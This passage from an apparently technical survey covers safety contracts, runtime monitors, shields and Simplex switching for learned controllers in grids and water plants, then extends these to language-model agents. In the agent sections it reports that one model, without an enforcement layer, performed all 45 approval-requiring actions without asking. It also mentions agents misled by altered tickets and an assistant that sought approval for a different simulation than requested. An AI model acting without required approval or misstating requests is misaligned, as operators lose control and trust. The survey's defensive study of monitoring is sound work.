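For frequency control, engineers can avoid much of this work by choosing the right kind of network. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, studied inverters that each measure the local frequency and adjust their power. At each bus, the frequency follows

M dω/dt = p − Dω − u(ω) − (power flowing to other buses)

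where ω is the deviation from nominal frequency, M is the inertia, p is the net power supplied at the bus, D is the natural damping and u is the power that the inverter takes out of the grid. They prove that the frequency settles if every u is zero at zero deviation and never decreases as ω rises.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function made up of the energy in the generators' motion, the energy in the angle differences between buses, and a small correction. If ω* is the deviation at which the grid settles, the controller's main contribution to the function's rate of change is

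−(ω − ω*)(u(ω) − u(ω*))

When u never decreases, the two brackets never have opposite signs, so this contribution is never positive. The damping and the correction make the function decrease overall. The argument doesn't depend on the network's particular weights.

The remaining task is to build a network that can only have this shape. Cui and colleagues add up ReLU functions that switch on one after another. For positive deviations in hertz, an example is

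u(ω) = 20 ReLU(ω) + 30 ReLU(ω − 0.1) − 40 ReLU(ω − 0.2)

The curve's slope is 20 MW/Hz up to 0.1 Hz, 50 MW/Hz from 0.1 to 0.2 Hz, and 10 MW/Hz above that. Training may adjust these slopes and the points where they change, but it cannot make any slope negative. The proof still holds if the output is clamped to the inverter's power limits, because the clamped curve never decreases.

The idea was tested on a simulation of the 39-bus New England grid. A network without the restriction also appeared to train well, and its training loss levelled off, but each training run covered only two seconds of simulated time. When that network controlled the simulated grid, the frequency oscillated wildly. The restricted network kept the grid stable, even when the simulation used a more detailed generator model than the proof did.

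The theorem assumes lossless lines, voltages fixed at 1 pu and angle differences below 90 degrees between connected buses. It guarantees only that the frequency settles, so it would not prove the recovery rule from the section on languages, which sets a frequency floor and a 60-second deadline. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) extends the approach to a controller that also accumulates past deviations and so brings the grid to an optimal steady state.

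### Voltage control and the size of the response

A voltage controller's response must be limited in size as well as correct in direction. If a controller corrects the voltage once per step by 2.5 times the error, an error of 0.02 pu becomes −0.03 pu, then 0.045 pu, and keeps growing. Any factor above 2 makes the error grow, even though every correction is in the right direction.

*Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) therefore bounds the slope of each bus's controller. In its simulations, controllers with bounded slopes were stable, while unbounded ones produced large oscillations. An engineer choosing the bound has to know how strongly reactive power affects voltage on the particular grid.

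If buses can communicate, each controller does not have to be monotone by itself. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) replaces that rule with a condition on the controllers as a group, which allows a wider range of controllers in training.

### The microgrid study of November 2026

*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* proves stability without requiring a monotone network. Its controllers control when wind turbines release energy from their rotors after a sudden rise in load. The training examples come from an optimiser that is given the size of each disturbance in advance, whereas the network must infer it from measurements.

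The proof replaces each neuron's curve with a range that contains it. For example, the function tanh(v) always lies between 0 and v. A matrix inequality then ensures that a Lyapunov function decreases at every step, whichever curve within that range each neuron follows. Training alternates between imitating the optimiser and satisfying this inequality.

An experiment with a simpler, linear controller shows why the inequality matters. Without a stability condition, the controller kept the first frequency dip above the limit, but the frequency then began to diverge. The frequency stayed stable when the condition was added.

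The full test used a simulated microgrid with two 2 MW diesel generators and three 1 MW wind turbines, and a minimum frequency limit of 59.5 Hz. After a sudden shortfall of 0.75 MW, the frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the neural controller and about 59.5 Hz with it. With the controller, the frequency also stayed at about 59.5 Hz after shortfalls of 0.65 and 0.70 MW. In another test, two neural controllers at different buses kept both generators within the limit without communicating.

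The proof covers only the stability of a linear model with four variables, despite the "performance-guaranteed" in the paper's title. The network learned the 59.5 Hz limit from examples, and because it imitated them imperfectly, the frequency sometimes fell slightly below that limit in tests on the linear model. The paper suggests training with a stricter limit to allow for such errors, but a guarantee would also need a proven bound on their size.

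### What each method must know about the plant

| Method | What the engineer must know | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| VerSAILLE | The plant's equations, bounds on its disturbances and an invariant | The limits hold for unlimited time |
| Learned certificate | The equations or, for a monotone plant, a simulator | The limits hold, or the system approaches its target |
| ReachECO | A region that contains every possible next state | The limits hold for a set number of steps, or for unlimited time |
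| Monotone frequency control | The general form of the equations, but not their numbers | The frequency settles |
| Microgrid controller | A linear model with its numbers | The linear model is stable |

These requirements matter most when the plant changes. If a line trips, the argument for monotone frequency control still applies as long as the grid stays connected, can still carry the required power and keeps its angle differences below 90 degrees. A proof based on particular equations covers the outage only if the engineer included the outage in the model from the start.

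The approaches also differ in what must be redone after retraining. A retrained monotone controller needs no new proof. With VerSAILLE, the proof about the plant remains valid, and only the network verifier has to be rerun. A learned certificate for one particular controller needs a new check and, if that fails, more training.

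## How is a contract checked and enforced while the system runs?

The proofs described so far apply to a model of the plant, and many learned controllers have no proof. In either case, an operator can check the contract while the system runs. A monitor reads the measurements as they arrive and reports whether the system is meeting the contract. A shield also replaces actions that would break it.

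### Verdicts on an unfinished run

At any moment, a monitor has seen only the beginning of a run that may continue indefinitely. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, study a version of linear temporal logic with three verdicts. A formula is true if every possible continuation of the run satisfies it, false if no continuation does, and undecided otherwise. A verdict of true or false is final because it covers every continuation.

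| Requirement | Can a monitor confirm it? | Can a monitor refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The water level is never below 1 m | No | Yes, at the first lower reading |
| The tank is full at some point | Yes, once it is full | No |
| After every dip, the frequency recovers within 60 seconds | No | Yes, when the 60 seconds are over |
| After every dip, the frequency eventually recovers | No | No |
| The battery is full infinitely often | No | No |

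A monitor can't confirm a "never" requirement, because a violation could still occur later, and it can't refute an "eventually" requirement that has no deadline, for the reason given in the section on languages. The requirements in the last two rows have both problems, so a monitor for them never reaches a verdict. The central promise of a GR(1) contract has the same form as the last row, so an operator can monitor the contract's invariants but not that promise.

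For a healthy plant, the verdict on most safety rules is therefore always "undecided". *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a refinement that adds two verdicts. A "never" rule that has not yet been broken is "presumably true", and an "eventually" rule that has not yet been satisfied is "presumably false".

One way to compute the verdicts is to rewrite the formula after every reading into a condition on the rest of the run. For example, the frequency must reach 49.8 Hz within 60 seconds of a dip. If it is still low one second later, the new formula requires it to reach 49.8 Hz within 59 seconds. If it is still low when no time remains, the verdict is false. Amjad and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that this method is correct, provided the program can simplify the formulas well enough.

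A tool can also build the whole monitor in advance as a finite-state machine. For the recovery rule, the states are the timer's values from 0 to 60, plus a "violated" state. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives a general construction that runs two machines side by side. One detects when the readings so far prove the formula, and the other detects when they refute it.

The monitor has to evaluate the formula as a whole, because a formula can be true while its parts are still undecided. For example, "the pump is on at some point, or it is off at some point" is true before the first reading, but neither half is decided yet. A contract still needs separate verdicts for its assumptions (A) and guarantees (G), because a single monitor for A ⇒ G would also report success in the IDLE state, when an assumption has failed.

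### Generated monitors for an inspection rover

*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called VANDA that automatically translates the guarantees in a contract into monitors. The contracts are written in RCL, a language for robots built with the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages. Each contract lists a node's inputs and outputs, the message channels that carry them, and the node's assumptions and guarantees in first-order logic.

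The test case is a simulated rover that inspects 12 points in a nuclear waste store and returns to the entrance if it detects dangerous radiation. One guarantee of its decision-making node is:

if the rover is at point i and has not inspected it, the command is "inspect i"

VANDA turns this implication into three conditions, at least one of which must be true in every message: the rover is not at point i, it has already inspected point i, or the command is "inspect i". The monitor reads each message and publishes an error if none of these is true. The researchers also had to make the decision-making node publish some internal information, such as its estimate of which point the rover has reached, so that the monitor could read and check it.

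In RCL's formal definition, a node delivers its output "eventually", which no monitor could refute. The generated monitors instead check every message. The word "eventually" also made a rule too weak when the researchers checked the decision-making program before operation. The rule "after reaching point 4, the rover eventually inspects" was also satisfied by a rover that skipped point 4 and inspected point 5, so they added a second version that uses the rover's record of inspected points.

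Over 30 runs, the monitors barely changed the time the rover needed, but they only report violations. Luckcuck and colleagues contrast them with RoboSC, which generates controllers that enforce requirements on ROS nodes. RoboSC lengthens the average control cycle by about 957%, but the added 33.5 microseconds would matter little to a controller that acts every few milliseconds.

VANDA does not generate monitors for assumptions. Luckcuck and colleagues reason that one node's assumption is usually another node's guarantee, which already has a monitor. Assumptions about the environment have no such monitor, so if one fails, the operator may see a broken guarantee and blame the wrong component. At a water or power plant, where assumptions about demand and weather are among the main ones, the operator would have to add monitors for them.

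A monitor also needs explicit tolerances. In 47 simulated trips, the rover stopped 21.4 cm from its target on average, within the 25 cm that its navigation software allowed. Luckcuck and colleagues concluded that the navigation node met its contract, but the worst trip ended 43 cm away. A monitor with the same 25 cm tolerance would have reported that trip as a violation.

### Physical invariants at a water-treatment plant

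Some faults do not show up in any single reading, but a monitor can detect them if the readings contradict one another. For example, a valve can report that it is closed while water flows through it, or an attacker can send false sensor values.

Researchers have studied this approach for years at the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) in Singapore, a small but fully working plant. It purifies about five gallons of water a minute in six stages, each with its own sensors, pumps and valves. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes two kinds of invariant for it. A state-dependent invariant applies only while the plant is in a certain state, in which, for example, a particular flow meter must show a non-zero reading. A state-agnostic invariant applies all the time. For a water tank it follows from

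x(k + 1) = x(k) + α(inflow − outflow)

where x is the level and α converts a flow into a change of level. The monitor compares the calculated level with the sensor reading and raises an alarm if they disagree by more than a threshold, which the researchers set by experiment. *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (2017) reports that the checks ran inside the plant's own controllers, so each one could watch its part of the process. These invariants describe the water and the equipment, so they would work equally well with a learned controller.

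A slow attack can stay below the threshold. Suppose the monitor for the 100 m² tank starts each hour's calculation from the latest reading and tolerates a difference of 5 cm. An attacker who raises the false reading by another 4 cm every hour never triggers the alarm. After 50 hours the sensor shows 3 m when the real level is 1 m. A calculation that never used the level sensor's readings would catch this, but small errors in the flow meters would add up and eventually cause false alarms.

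Engineers can derive such invariants from the plant's design or from its data. *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) derived two invariants from the design, one for the plant's first stage and one spanning its first three stages. The two invariants caused no false alarms on recorded data or at the plant, and they detected both attacks carried out there. Two attacks are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the paper calls the study preliminary.

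*Towards Learning and Verifying Invariants of Cyber-Physical Systems by Code Mutation* (2016) points out that invariants derived by hand cover only the relationships engineers expect. It and its successor, *Learning from Mutants* (2018), therefore learn invariants from data. They make small changes to the controllers' code to produce examples of abnormal behaviour, then train a classifier to tell these from normal operation. *INVARLLM* (2024) uses a language model to extract physical invariants and tests them on recordings from SWaT and from WADI, a water-distribution testbed with 123 sensors and actuators.

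A detector can look better on such recordings than it would be in service. The SWaT data contain one record per second, and about 12% of the 449,919 records from the attack period are anomalous. Suppose a detector flags 90% of anomalous seconds and 0.1% of normal ones. On these data, 99% of its alarms would be real. At a plant that is under attack for one hour a year, only about 9% would be real, and operators would get about 86 false alarms a day.

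### Blocking, replacing, projecting and switching

Enforcement begins where a monitor predicts that the next action would break the contract. Suppose the original tank is at 1.5 m with the pump off, and a learned controller proposes an inflow of 60 m³/h. The permitted range at this level is 100 to 200 m³/h. The operator could have installed any of four responses:

| Response | Inflow (m³/h) | Possible level an hour later (m) |
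|---|---|---|
| Block the command, so the pump stays off | 0 | 0 to 1.0 |
| Replace it with a fixed emergency setting | 150 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Project it to the nearest permitted value | 100 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Switch to a fallback controller | Depends on the controller | Within the limits, if the controller is verified |

Blocking is the worst choice here, because the plant keeps changing when the controller does nothing. It works better for optional actions, such as many of a language-model agent's tool calls. Like the barrier-function filters described earlier, projection changes the command as little as possible, but in the worst case it leaves the plant at the edge of its limits. It also requires calculating the whole permitted range. Switching requires only deciding when the fallback controller has to take over.

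### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture consists of an unverified controller, a simpler fallback controller with a safety proof, and a decision module that chooses between them at every step. The module has to switch to the fallback controller while the state is still recoverable, meaning that the fallback controller can keep the plant safe from then on. It therefore has to switch before a limit is broken, because the fallback controller needs room to act.

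Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derive the switching rule from a barrier function h. Every state with h > 0 is recoverable. For each proposed action, the module predicts the value of h one control step ahead:

ĥ = h + ηh′ + (η²/2)h″ + …

Here η is the length of the step, and h′ and h″ are the first and second rates of change of h under that action. The series stops after a few terms, and λ is a bound on the error from leaving out the rest. The fallback controller takes over if

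ĥ − λ ≤ 0

For example, if h is 0.050 and falls at a steady 10 per second, with η = 0.0032 seconds and λ = 0.002, the prediction is 0.018, or 0.016 after subtracting λ, so the learned controller stays in control. One step later, h is 0.018 and the prediction is −0.014, so the fallback controller takes over.

The bound λ is valid only within a known operating range, so the module also switches if the plant could leave that range within one step. This rule only requires evaluating a polynomial, whereas earlier versions of the design calculated every reachable state at each step.

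The safety proof has a small gap because it treats the value of h predicted for the end of the step as the minimum for the whole step. This is correct if h only falls during the step, and harmless if h only rises, because h starts above zero. But h could in principle drop below zero and recover before the step ends. An engineer could close the gap by bounding h over the whole step.

### Results on a simulated microgrid

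Damare and colleagues tested the design on a simulated microgrid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The controller had to keep the solar inverter's voltage within 3% of 480 V, and it made a decision every 3.2 milliseconds. The unverified controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The fallback was a droop controller, a standard design that adjusts the inverter in proportion to its power.

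The first test measured how early the module switches, using a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage in place of the neural network. Over 100 runs, the module switched at 492.1 V on average, just below the limit of 494.4 V. That was about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded the limit.

The real neural network brought the voltage to its target in 68 to 81 milliseconds on average, depending on which devices were connected, while the droop controller took 102 to 116 milliseconds. The module never switched in these runs, so the operator would have had the full benefit of the learned controller.

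A search for starting states that would make the neural network fail found 8, 6 and 5 among 100,000 candidates for each of three configurations. All of these states led to a voltage violation when the network was in sole control, but none did with the decision module. Random testing would rarely have found them.

The module returns control to the neural network when h is large enough to stay positive for about m more steps at its current rate of change. Safety does not depend on this rule, because the module would switch back to the fallback controller if it returned control too early. The fallback controller was in charge for an average of 7 or 8 steps with m = 2, and 16 to 19 with m = 4. During these periods, the researchers retrained the network, with a large penalty for actions that trigger a switch. After retraining with m = 2, the network still failed from some of the dangerous states,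 but with m = 3 or 4 it no longer failed from any of them.

The guarantee applies to a mathematical model without noise, and each configuration needs its own barrier function. The simulator's voltages differed from the model's by at most 0.21%, which is small compared with the 3% limit, but the switching rule has no margin for this difference. The tests excluded runs in which the battery changes between charging and discharging.

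### Doing without a verified fallback

A safety proof for the fallback controller can be as hard to obtain as one for the learned controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for it. Their decision module always keeps a backup plan, a sequence of commands that it has already checked. Each step works as follows:

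1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller, which may itself be a neural network, proposes a plan that begins with this command.
3. The decision module checks by simulation or reachability analysis that the plant stays within its limits throughout the plan, and for ever after if the last command is repeated.
4. If the plan passes, it becomes the new backup. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the old backup stays in place.
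5. The plant receives the first command of the current backup.

For example, a battery holds 11.5 kWh and must never drop below 10 kWh. It is discharging at 30 kW, and its power can be reduced by at most 10 kW per minute. The learned controller proposes 40 kW for the next minute. Even if the battery then reduced its power as fast as it could, it would discharge at 40, 30, 20, 10 and then 0 kW in successive minutes, which would use 1.67 kWh and leave 9.83 kWh. The module therefore rejects the proposal and continues with the old backup of 20, 10 and 0 kW, which leaves 11 kWh. A check of only the next minute would have accepted 40 kW, because the battery would still hold 10.8 kWh after that minute.

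Mehmood and colleagues prove that the plant stays within its limits if it starts with a safe plan and the module never accepts an unsafe one. The proof does not require either controller to be correct. They tested the approach on groups of robots and simulated F-16 aircraft, not on energy systems.

The method is easiest to use when the plant has a safe resting state, as a battery does at zero power. The water tank has none, because its customers keep drawing water. A constant inflow of 150 m³/h overflows the tank if demand stays at 50 m³/h, and a constant inflow of 50 m³/h empties it if demand stays at 150 m³/h. No fixed list of inflows is safe indefinitely, so the plan would have to end with a controller that responds to the water level. Mehmood and colleagues suggest ending with a controller known to be stable near its target state, which requires a small part of the proof they set out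 to avoid.

### Shielding on simulated power grids

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* tests a simpler shield on transmission grids. It uses Grid2Op, a simulator for learned grid controllers. Before each action, the shield simulates one step ahead and rejects the action if any line would exceed its limit. In the main stress test, a line on a 14-bus grid was out of service from the start of each run. The table gives averages over 20 runs, with line loading as a multiple of the rating:

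| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Peak line loading | Rejected actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The paper describes the line limits as hard invariants that the shield enforces while the grid is running. In this test, the shield tripled the survival time of the ordinary policy, but it did not enforce the limits, since the average peak loading was still 14% above the rating.

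A one-step check can fail when no permitted action is good enough. Suppose two parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry 57 MW each, and one of them trips. The other now carries 114 MW. According to the paper's appendix, the controller could only disconnect a line or do nothing. Disconnecting the remaining line would cut off the customers, and doing nothing would leave it overloaded. The shield rejects whatever the policy proposes and falls back on doing nothing, with no guarantee that this is safe. Only an earlier decision could have prevented the overload, by keeping each line at 50 MW or less while both were working.

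The check can also accept an action that makes a later overload unavoidable, just as a one-hour check accepts leaving the pump off in the tank with ramp limits. A shield that tested for membership in a controlled invariant set would avoid both problems if the set accounted for possible outages. Nobody can yet compute such a set exactly for a large grid. Checking several steps ahead would help with overloads that develop slowly, and the paper lists this as future work.

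The two-level policy, which chooses among a fixed set of switching actions, survived every run. Its shield intervened only once in four runs on average, so the policy accounts for most of this result. On a larger grid, without the forced outage, the ordinary policy also survived all 200 steps without a shield. Its peak loading was 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the complete system, so that test is weak evidence about the shield's effect.

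These results need caution for other reasons too. The study is a small preprint by one author, and its text is unfinished, with a note to replace two figures still in it. The loading limit is 1.0 in one place and 0.98 in another. Rejected actions are replaced by the nearest safe action in the main text, but by no action in the appendix. Albustami and colleagues' tests on more detailed grid models are better documented and support the same conclusion, since their filter also often had no permitted command that was strong enough.

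### The cost of intervening too often

A decision module that rejects every new plan is safe but makes the learned controller useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about transparency. It shows that the learned controller's commands always reach the plant if that controller always leaves the plant recoverable, the fallback controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. In practice, the checks are approximate and reject some safe actions.

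Wide assumptions are a common cause of unnecessary intervention. At a level of 1.5 m, the tank's contract requires an inflow of at least 100 m³/h because demand might reach 150 m³/h. If winter demand never exceeds 120 m³/h, an inflow of 70 m³/h would be enough, and the shield would force the pump to move up to 30 m³/h more than necessary, perhaps when electricity is most expensive. A separate winter contract would avoid the extra pumping, but the operator would need a monitor to check that demand stays at or below 120 m³/h.

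An intervention can also make things worse. On the larger grid in the Grid2Op study, the shield rejected about 19 actions per run when used without the two-level policy, and peak loading was 0.91, slightly higher than the 0.88 of the ordinary policy without a shield. The shield may not be the cause, because the paper describes this version inconsistently, once as a learned policy and once as random actions. But a shield could plausibly have this effect, since relieving a line sometimes requires a switching action that briefly overloads another, and a shield that checks only one step ahead will always reject that action.

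A shield still needs a good policy to choose among the actions it allows. Under normal conditions on the 14-bus grid, random actions that passed the safety check kept the grid running for an average of only 102 steps, while the learned policy without a shield averaged 164.

The rate of interventions is therefore worth monitoring. In the stress test, the shield rejected about one in seven of the policy's actions, a sign that training had not prepared the policy for a missing line. If the rate rises at a real plant, either the controller or the plant has probably changed. An operator can use the rejected actions to retrain the controller, as Damare and colleagues did.

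## How do contracts work when the controller is a language-model agent?

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads the operator's request and outputs text that names a tool, such as a power flow solver or a breaker command, and gives the tool's input values. An ordinary program runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The loop ends when the model outputs an answer instead of a tool call.

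Neural network verification can't help here. Even small language models have billions of parameters, far more than the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. The input is an even harder obstacle, because nobody can define a range of acceptable texts the way the tank's precondition defined a range of water levels. An agent may also read maintenance tickets, manuals and alarm notes that outsiders have written or altered. An engineer therefore has to assume that the model could propose any command.

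The model's text has no effect on the grid until a program runs the tool call it contains, so the contract applies at that point. It restricts each tool call and the order of the calls, much as a shield restricts the actions of a reinforcement-learning policy. The contract stays valid if the operator switches to another model.

### Preconditions and postconditions for tools

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, give every tool a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. They add policy rules, which restrict the order of calls and the data that passes between them. Their own examples come from customer service, but the same form suits a grid. Suppose an agent takes lines out of service for maintenance with two tools:

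| Tool | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| simulate(L) | L is an existing line | Returns the highest loading on any other line if L is out, as a fraction of its rating |
| open(L) | L is on the list of lines that the agent may switch | Returns the status "open" |

A policy rule could then require:

for every call open(L), there is an earlier call simulate(L) that returned at most 1

This rule has a gap. Suppose three parallel lines, each rated at 70 MW, carry 40 MW each. The agent simulates losing the first line, then separately simulates losing the second. Both simulations pass because the remaining two lines would carry 60 MW each. The agent then opens both lines, and the third has to carry 120 MW. The second simulation was out of date once the first line was open. The rule also has to forbid any other switching after a simulation and before the opening it supports.

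Before any tool runs, the model writes a plan made up of steps and branches. He and colleagues' system, Soteria, translates the plan for Dafny, a program verifier, which checks three things:

- Every call satisfies its tool's precondition.
- The plan cannot get stuck.
- Every path through the plan follows the policy rules.

The verifier tracks the facts established at each step. After the simulation, it can assume the tool's postcondition. On the branch that opens the line, it can also assume that the returned loading r was at most 1. These facts, together with those from earlier steps, must imply the next tool's precondition. If the plan opens the line when r < 1 and alerts the operator when r > 1, neither branch applies when r is exactly 1, so the plan gets stuck and the verifier rejects it. The model can then repair the plan, with up to eight retries in the tests. If no plan passes every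 check, Soteria continues with the best partly verified one.

The model may also depart from its plan, so a monitor checks every call during the run. It blocks any call that would break a precondition or a policy rule, and the plan shows the model which steps remain. The monitor also checks the postcondition after each call and aborts the run if it is false, because the proof about the plan relies on it.

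He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks in airline service, online retail, and work with files and documents. It broke none of the formal rules, while the alternatives followed them in at most 93% of tasks in any test. A monitor that blocks every violation of these rules should achieve exactly this. The more informative result is how many tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule. For Claude Opus 4.6, the shares were:

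| Tasks | Best alternative | Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 11.6% | 18.6% |

On the 50 airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations when it had verified plans but no monitor. A monitor alone cannot ensure that a required later step happens, such as closing a line again after maintenance, but the verifier can check that every successful path through the plan includes that step. The extra planning raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from about 32 to 80 cents.

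Two of the method's assumptions are harder to satisfy on a grid. The "open" tool might return "open" once it has sent the command, even if the breaker has jammed. Aborting a run can also be dangerous halfway through a switching sequence, because power keeps flowing through whichever lines are still closed. An operator would need a verified way to finish or undo the sequence.

The rules also need human review. Language models drafted them, and the researchers spent a few hours on each set of tasks checking 24 to 41 formulas. When they later audited the results, they still had to correct some rules and add missing ones.

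### Assumptions and guarantees over a whole session

ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, writes its contracts in a version of linear temporal logic for finite sequences. The assumption concerns things that the agent does not control, such as tool results and permissions, and the guarantee concerns the agent's calls. For an agent that can disconnect customers to relieve an overloaded line, known as load shedding, a contract could be:

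- Assumption: G ¬bad
- Guarantee: ((¬shed U approved) ∨ G ¬shed) ∧ G(total ≤ 20)

"Bad" means that a tool has returned measurements that failed a validity check, "shed" means that the agent calls the load-shedding tool, and "approved" means that an operator has given permission. The total is the load shed so far in the session, in megawatts. The guarantee forbids shedding before approval and limits the total to 20 MW. If the limit applied to each call separately, the agent could shed 100 MW in five calls.

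ContrAgent can respond to a violation in three ways. In this example, it could block a request to shed 30 MW, redirect a premature request to the approval tool, or escalate to a human when the measurements are bad. The agent receives a message with the contract's name and an explanation of the problem, so it can try something else.

Under the plain definition of a contract, the agent would not have to meet its guarantee if bad measurements broke the assumption. ContrAgent instead intervenes at the first event that permanently breaks either the assumption or the guarantee, and reports which one failed. This prevents the IDLE state from being treated as a pass.

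A contract may require that every disconnected customer eventually be reconnected. This rule stays pending until the session ends, when ContrAgent reminds the agent of the unfinished task and records a failure if the agent still does not do it. By then, the customers may have been without power for hours, so a grid contract should set a deadline for reconnecting them.

The main test of enforcement covered seven areas of customer service, with 40 tasks in each. Some tasks were permitted under the rules and others were forbidden:

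| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks blocked by rules in the prompt fell to 45%, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The weaker agent also completed fewer permitted tasks (68% with ContrAgent), because contracts block wrong calls without correcting them.

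The same contracts did less well on recorded runs of 23 models, where they detected about 75% of the unsafe runs. Most of the missed runs broke rules that the contracts did not cover, so interpreting the tool calls more accurately would hardly have helped.

### A control-room assistant

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built similar rules into an assistant for transmission operators. It answers questions about a 35-bus model of the Greek network and can start simulations and forecasts. A program between the language model and the tools enforces four invariants:

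- Only tools on an approved list run.
- No run exceeds its limit on the number of steps.
- No tool with side effects runs without the operator's approval.
- Every number in the results shown to the operator comes from the tools or from checked inputs.

Each approval works only once, and only for the exact tool and values that the operator saw. All four invariants held in 1,416 runs with four language models. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the program, one of the four models carried out, without asking, all 45 actions that needed approval.

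These invariants cover procedure, so a run can satisfy them and still be wrong. In three runs, the operator asked for a simulation with two lines out of service, but the model requested approval for a simulation with only one out. The program correctly held the request for approval, so no invariant failed. An operator who approved it without looking closely would have received results for a different simulation from the one they asked for.

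### Simulating a command before release

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) checks whether an approved command would overload a line, which rules about the order of calls do not determine. The agent has no direct access to the grid's equipment and can propose only four kinds of command: change a generator's output, open a line or transformer, shed a fraction of the load at a bus, or do nothing.

A program first checks that the command has the right format and that its numbers are in range. It then applies the command to a copy of the current grid state and solves the DC power flow equations:

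p = AᵀBAθ and f = BAθ

Here p is the power fed in at each bus, θ the voltage angles, f the flow on each line, A a matrix that describes how the lines connect the buses, and B a matrix of their electrical properties. The program solves the first equation for θ and obtains the flows from the second. It releases the command only if the predicted state is in the safe set S, which means that:

- the grid is still connected and the equations have a solution
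- every line flow is within its rating
- every generator is within its minimum and maximum output
- load shedding is within its limits, both in total and for critical loads

Otherwise the program takes no control action, lists the violated conditions, and refers the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller. As with the Grid2Op shield, taking no action may be unsafe if the grid is already in trouble.

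Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside S, under three assumptions:

1. Every request to the equipment passes through the check.
2. The equipment carries out only released commands.
3. The model predicts exactly the quantities that S restricts.

The proof is that a released command has a predicted next state in S, the third assumption makes that prediction correct, and the first two ensure that no command bypasses the check. The first two assumptions concern access control, which an operator can design and inspect. The third is never exactly true, because the DC model is an approximation and measurements contain errors.

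### What the 14-bus test shows

Rafy tested the program on a standard 14-bus grid with five generators and 20 lines and transformers. The proposals came from a random generator, not a language model. In 500 trials meant to represent a misled agent, Rafy set the probability of an unsafe command to 84%, and 421 of the proposed commands were unsafe. In another 500 trials, meant to represent normal use, the probability was 6%.

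Four methods received the same proposals. In the 500 trials with a misled agent, they let through the following numbers of unsafe commands:

| Method | Unsafe commands released |
|---|---|
| No check | 421 |
| Format check | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious phrases | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The format check stopped nothing because every unsafe command was well formed. An order to open a heavily loaded line has the same format as an order to open an idle one. Over all 1,000 trials, TwinGridShield rejected 461 commands. Of these, 330 would have overloaded a line, 66 would have cut off part of the grid, and 65 would have shed too much load.

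The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety on a real grid, because Rafy used the same DC model, grid state and limits to label commands as safe or unsafe and to decide which ones to release. As Rafy acknowledges, the test confirms only that the code applies its own model correctly. The number of unsafe proposals, 421, depends on the generator's settings, so it does not measure how often a real language model would make such proposals.

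### When the model is wrong

A second experiment is more informative. TwinGridShield kept its original model while Rafy changed the "real" grid that determined which commands were unsafe. In one version, the real load at each bus differed at random from the measured load, by up to a set percentage. In the other, every real line rating was below the modelled one by that percentage. The table shows the share of unsafe commands that the check released:

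| Error | Load measurements | Line ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Load errors do less harm than line ratings that are all too high. Some buses have more load than measured and others less, so the effects on a line partly cancel out. When all the ratings are too high, every limit is too loose. This can plausibly happen on a hot day if the model still uses cool-weather ratings.

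Suppose two parallel lines carry 45 MW each, and the model rates each at 100 MW. Opening one puts 90 MW on the other, so the check allows the command. If the real rating is only 80 MW, the remaining line is overloaded. An engineer who knows that real ratings may be up to 20% below the modelled ones can compare flows with 80% of the modelled rating. The check would then reject this command, and every command it allowed would respect the real ratings, provided the predicted flows were right. It would also reject some safe commands when the modelled ratings are correct.

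Safety margins of this kind do not cover everything the DC model omits, including voltages and the grid's behaviour in the first seconds after switching. The test also covered only single commands, so a series of individually safe commands could still leave the grid with no safe next step.

### When the agent and the check share the same data

The agent and the check usually rely on the same measurements and network records. If these are wrong, the same error may lead the agent to propose an unsafe command and the check to approve it. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested this on a simulated 123-bus feeder with 26 solar installations and a voltage limit of 1.05 pu. The requests were to let some installations feed in more power, which raises the voltage.

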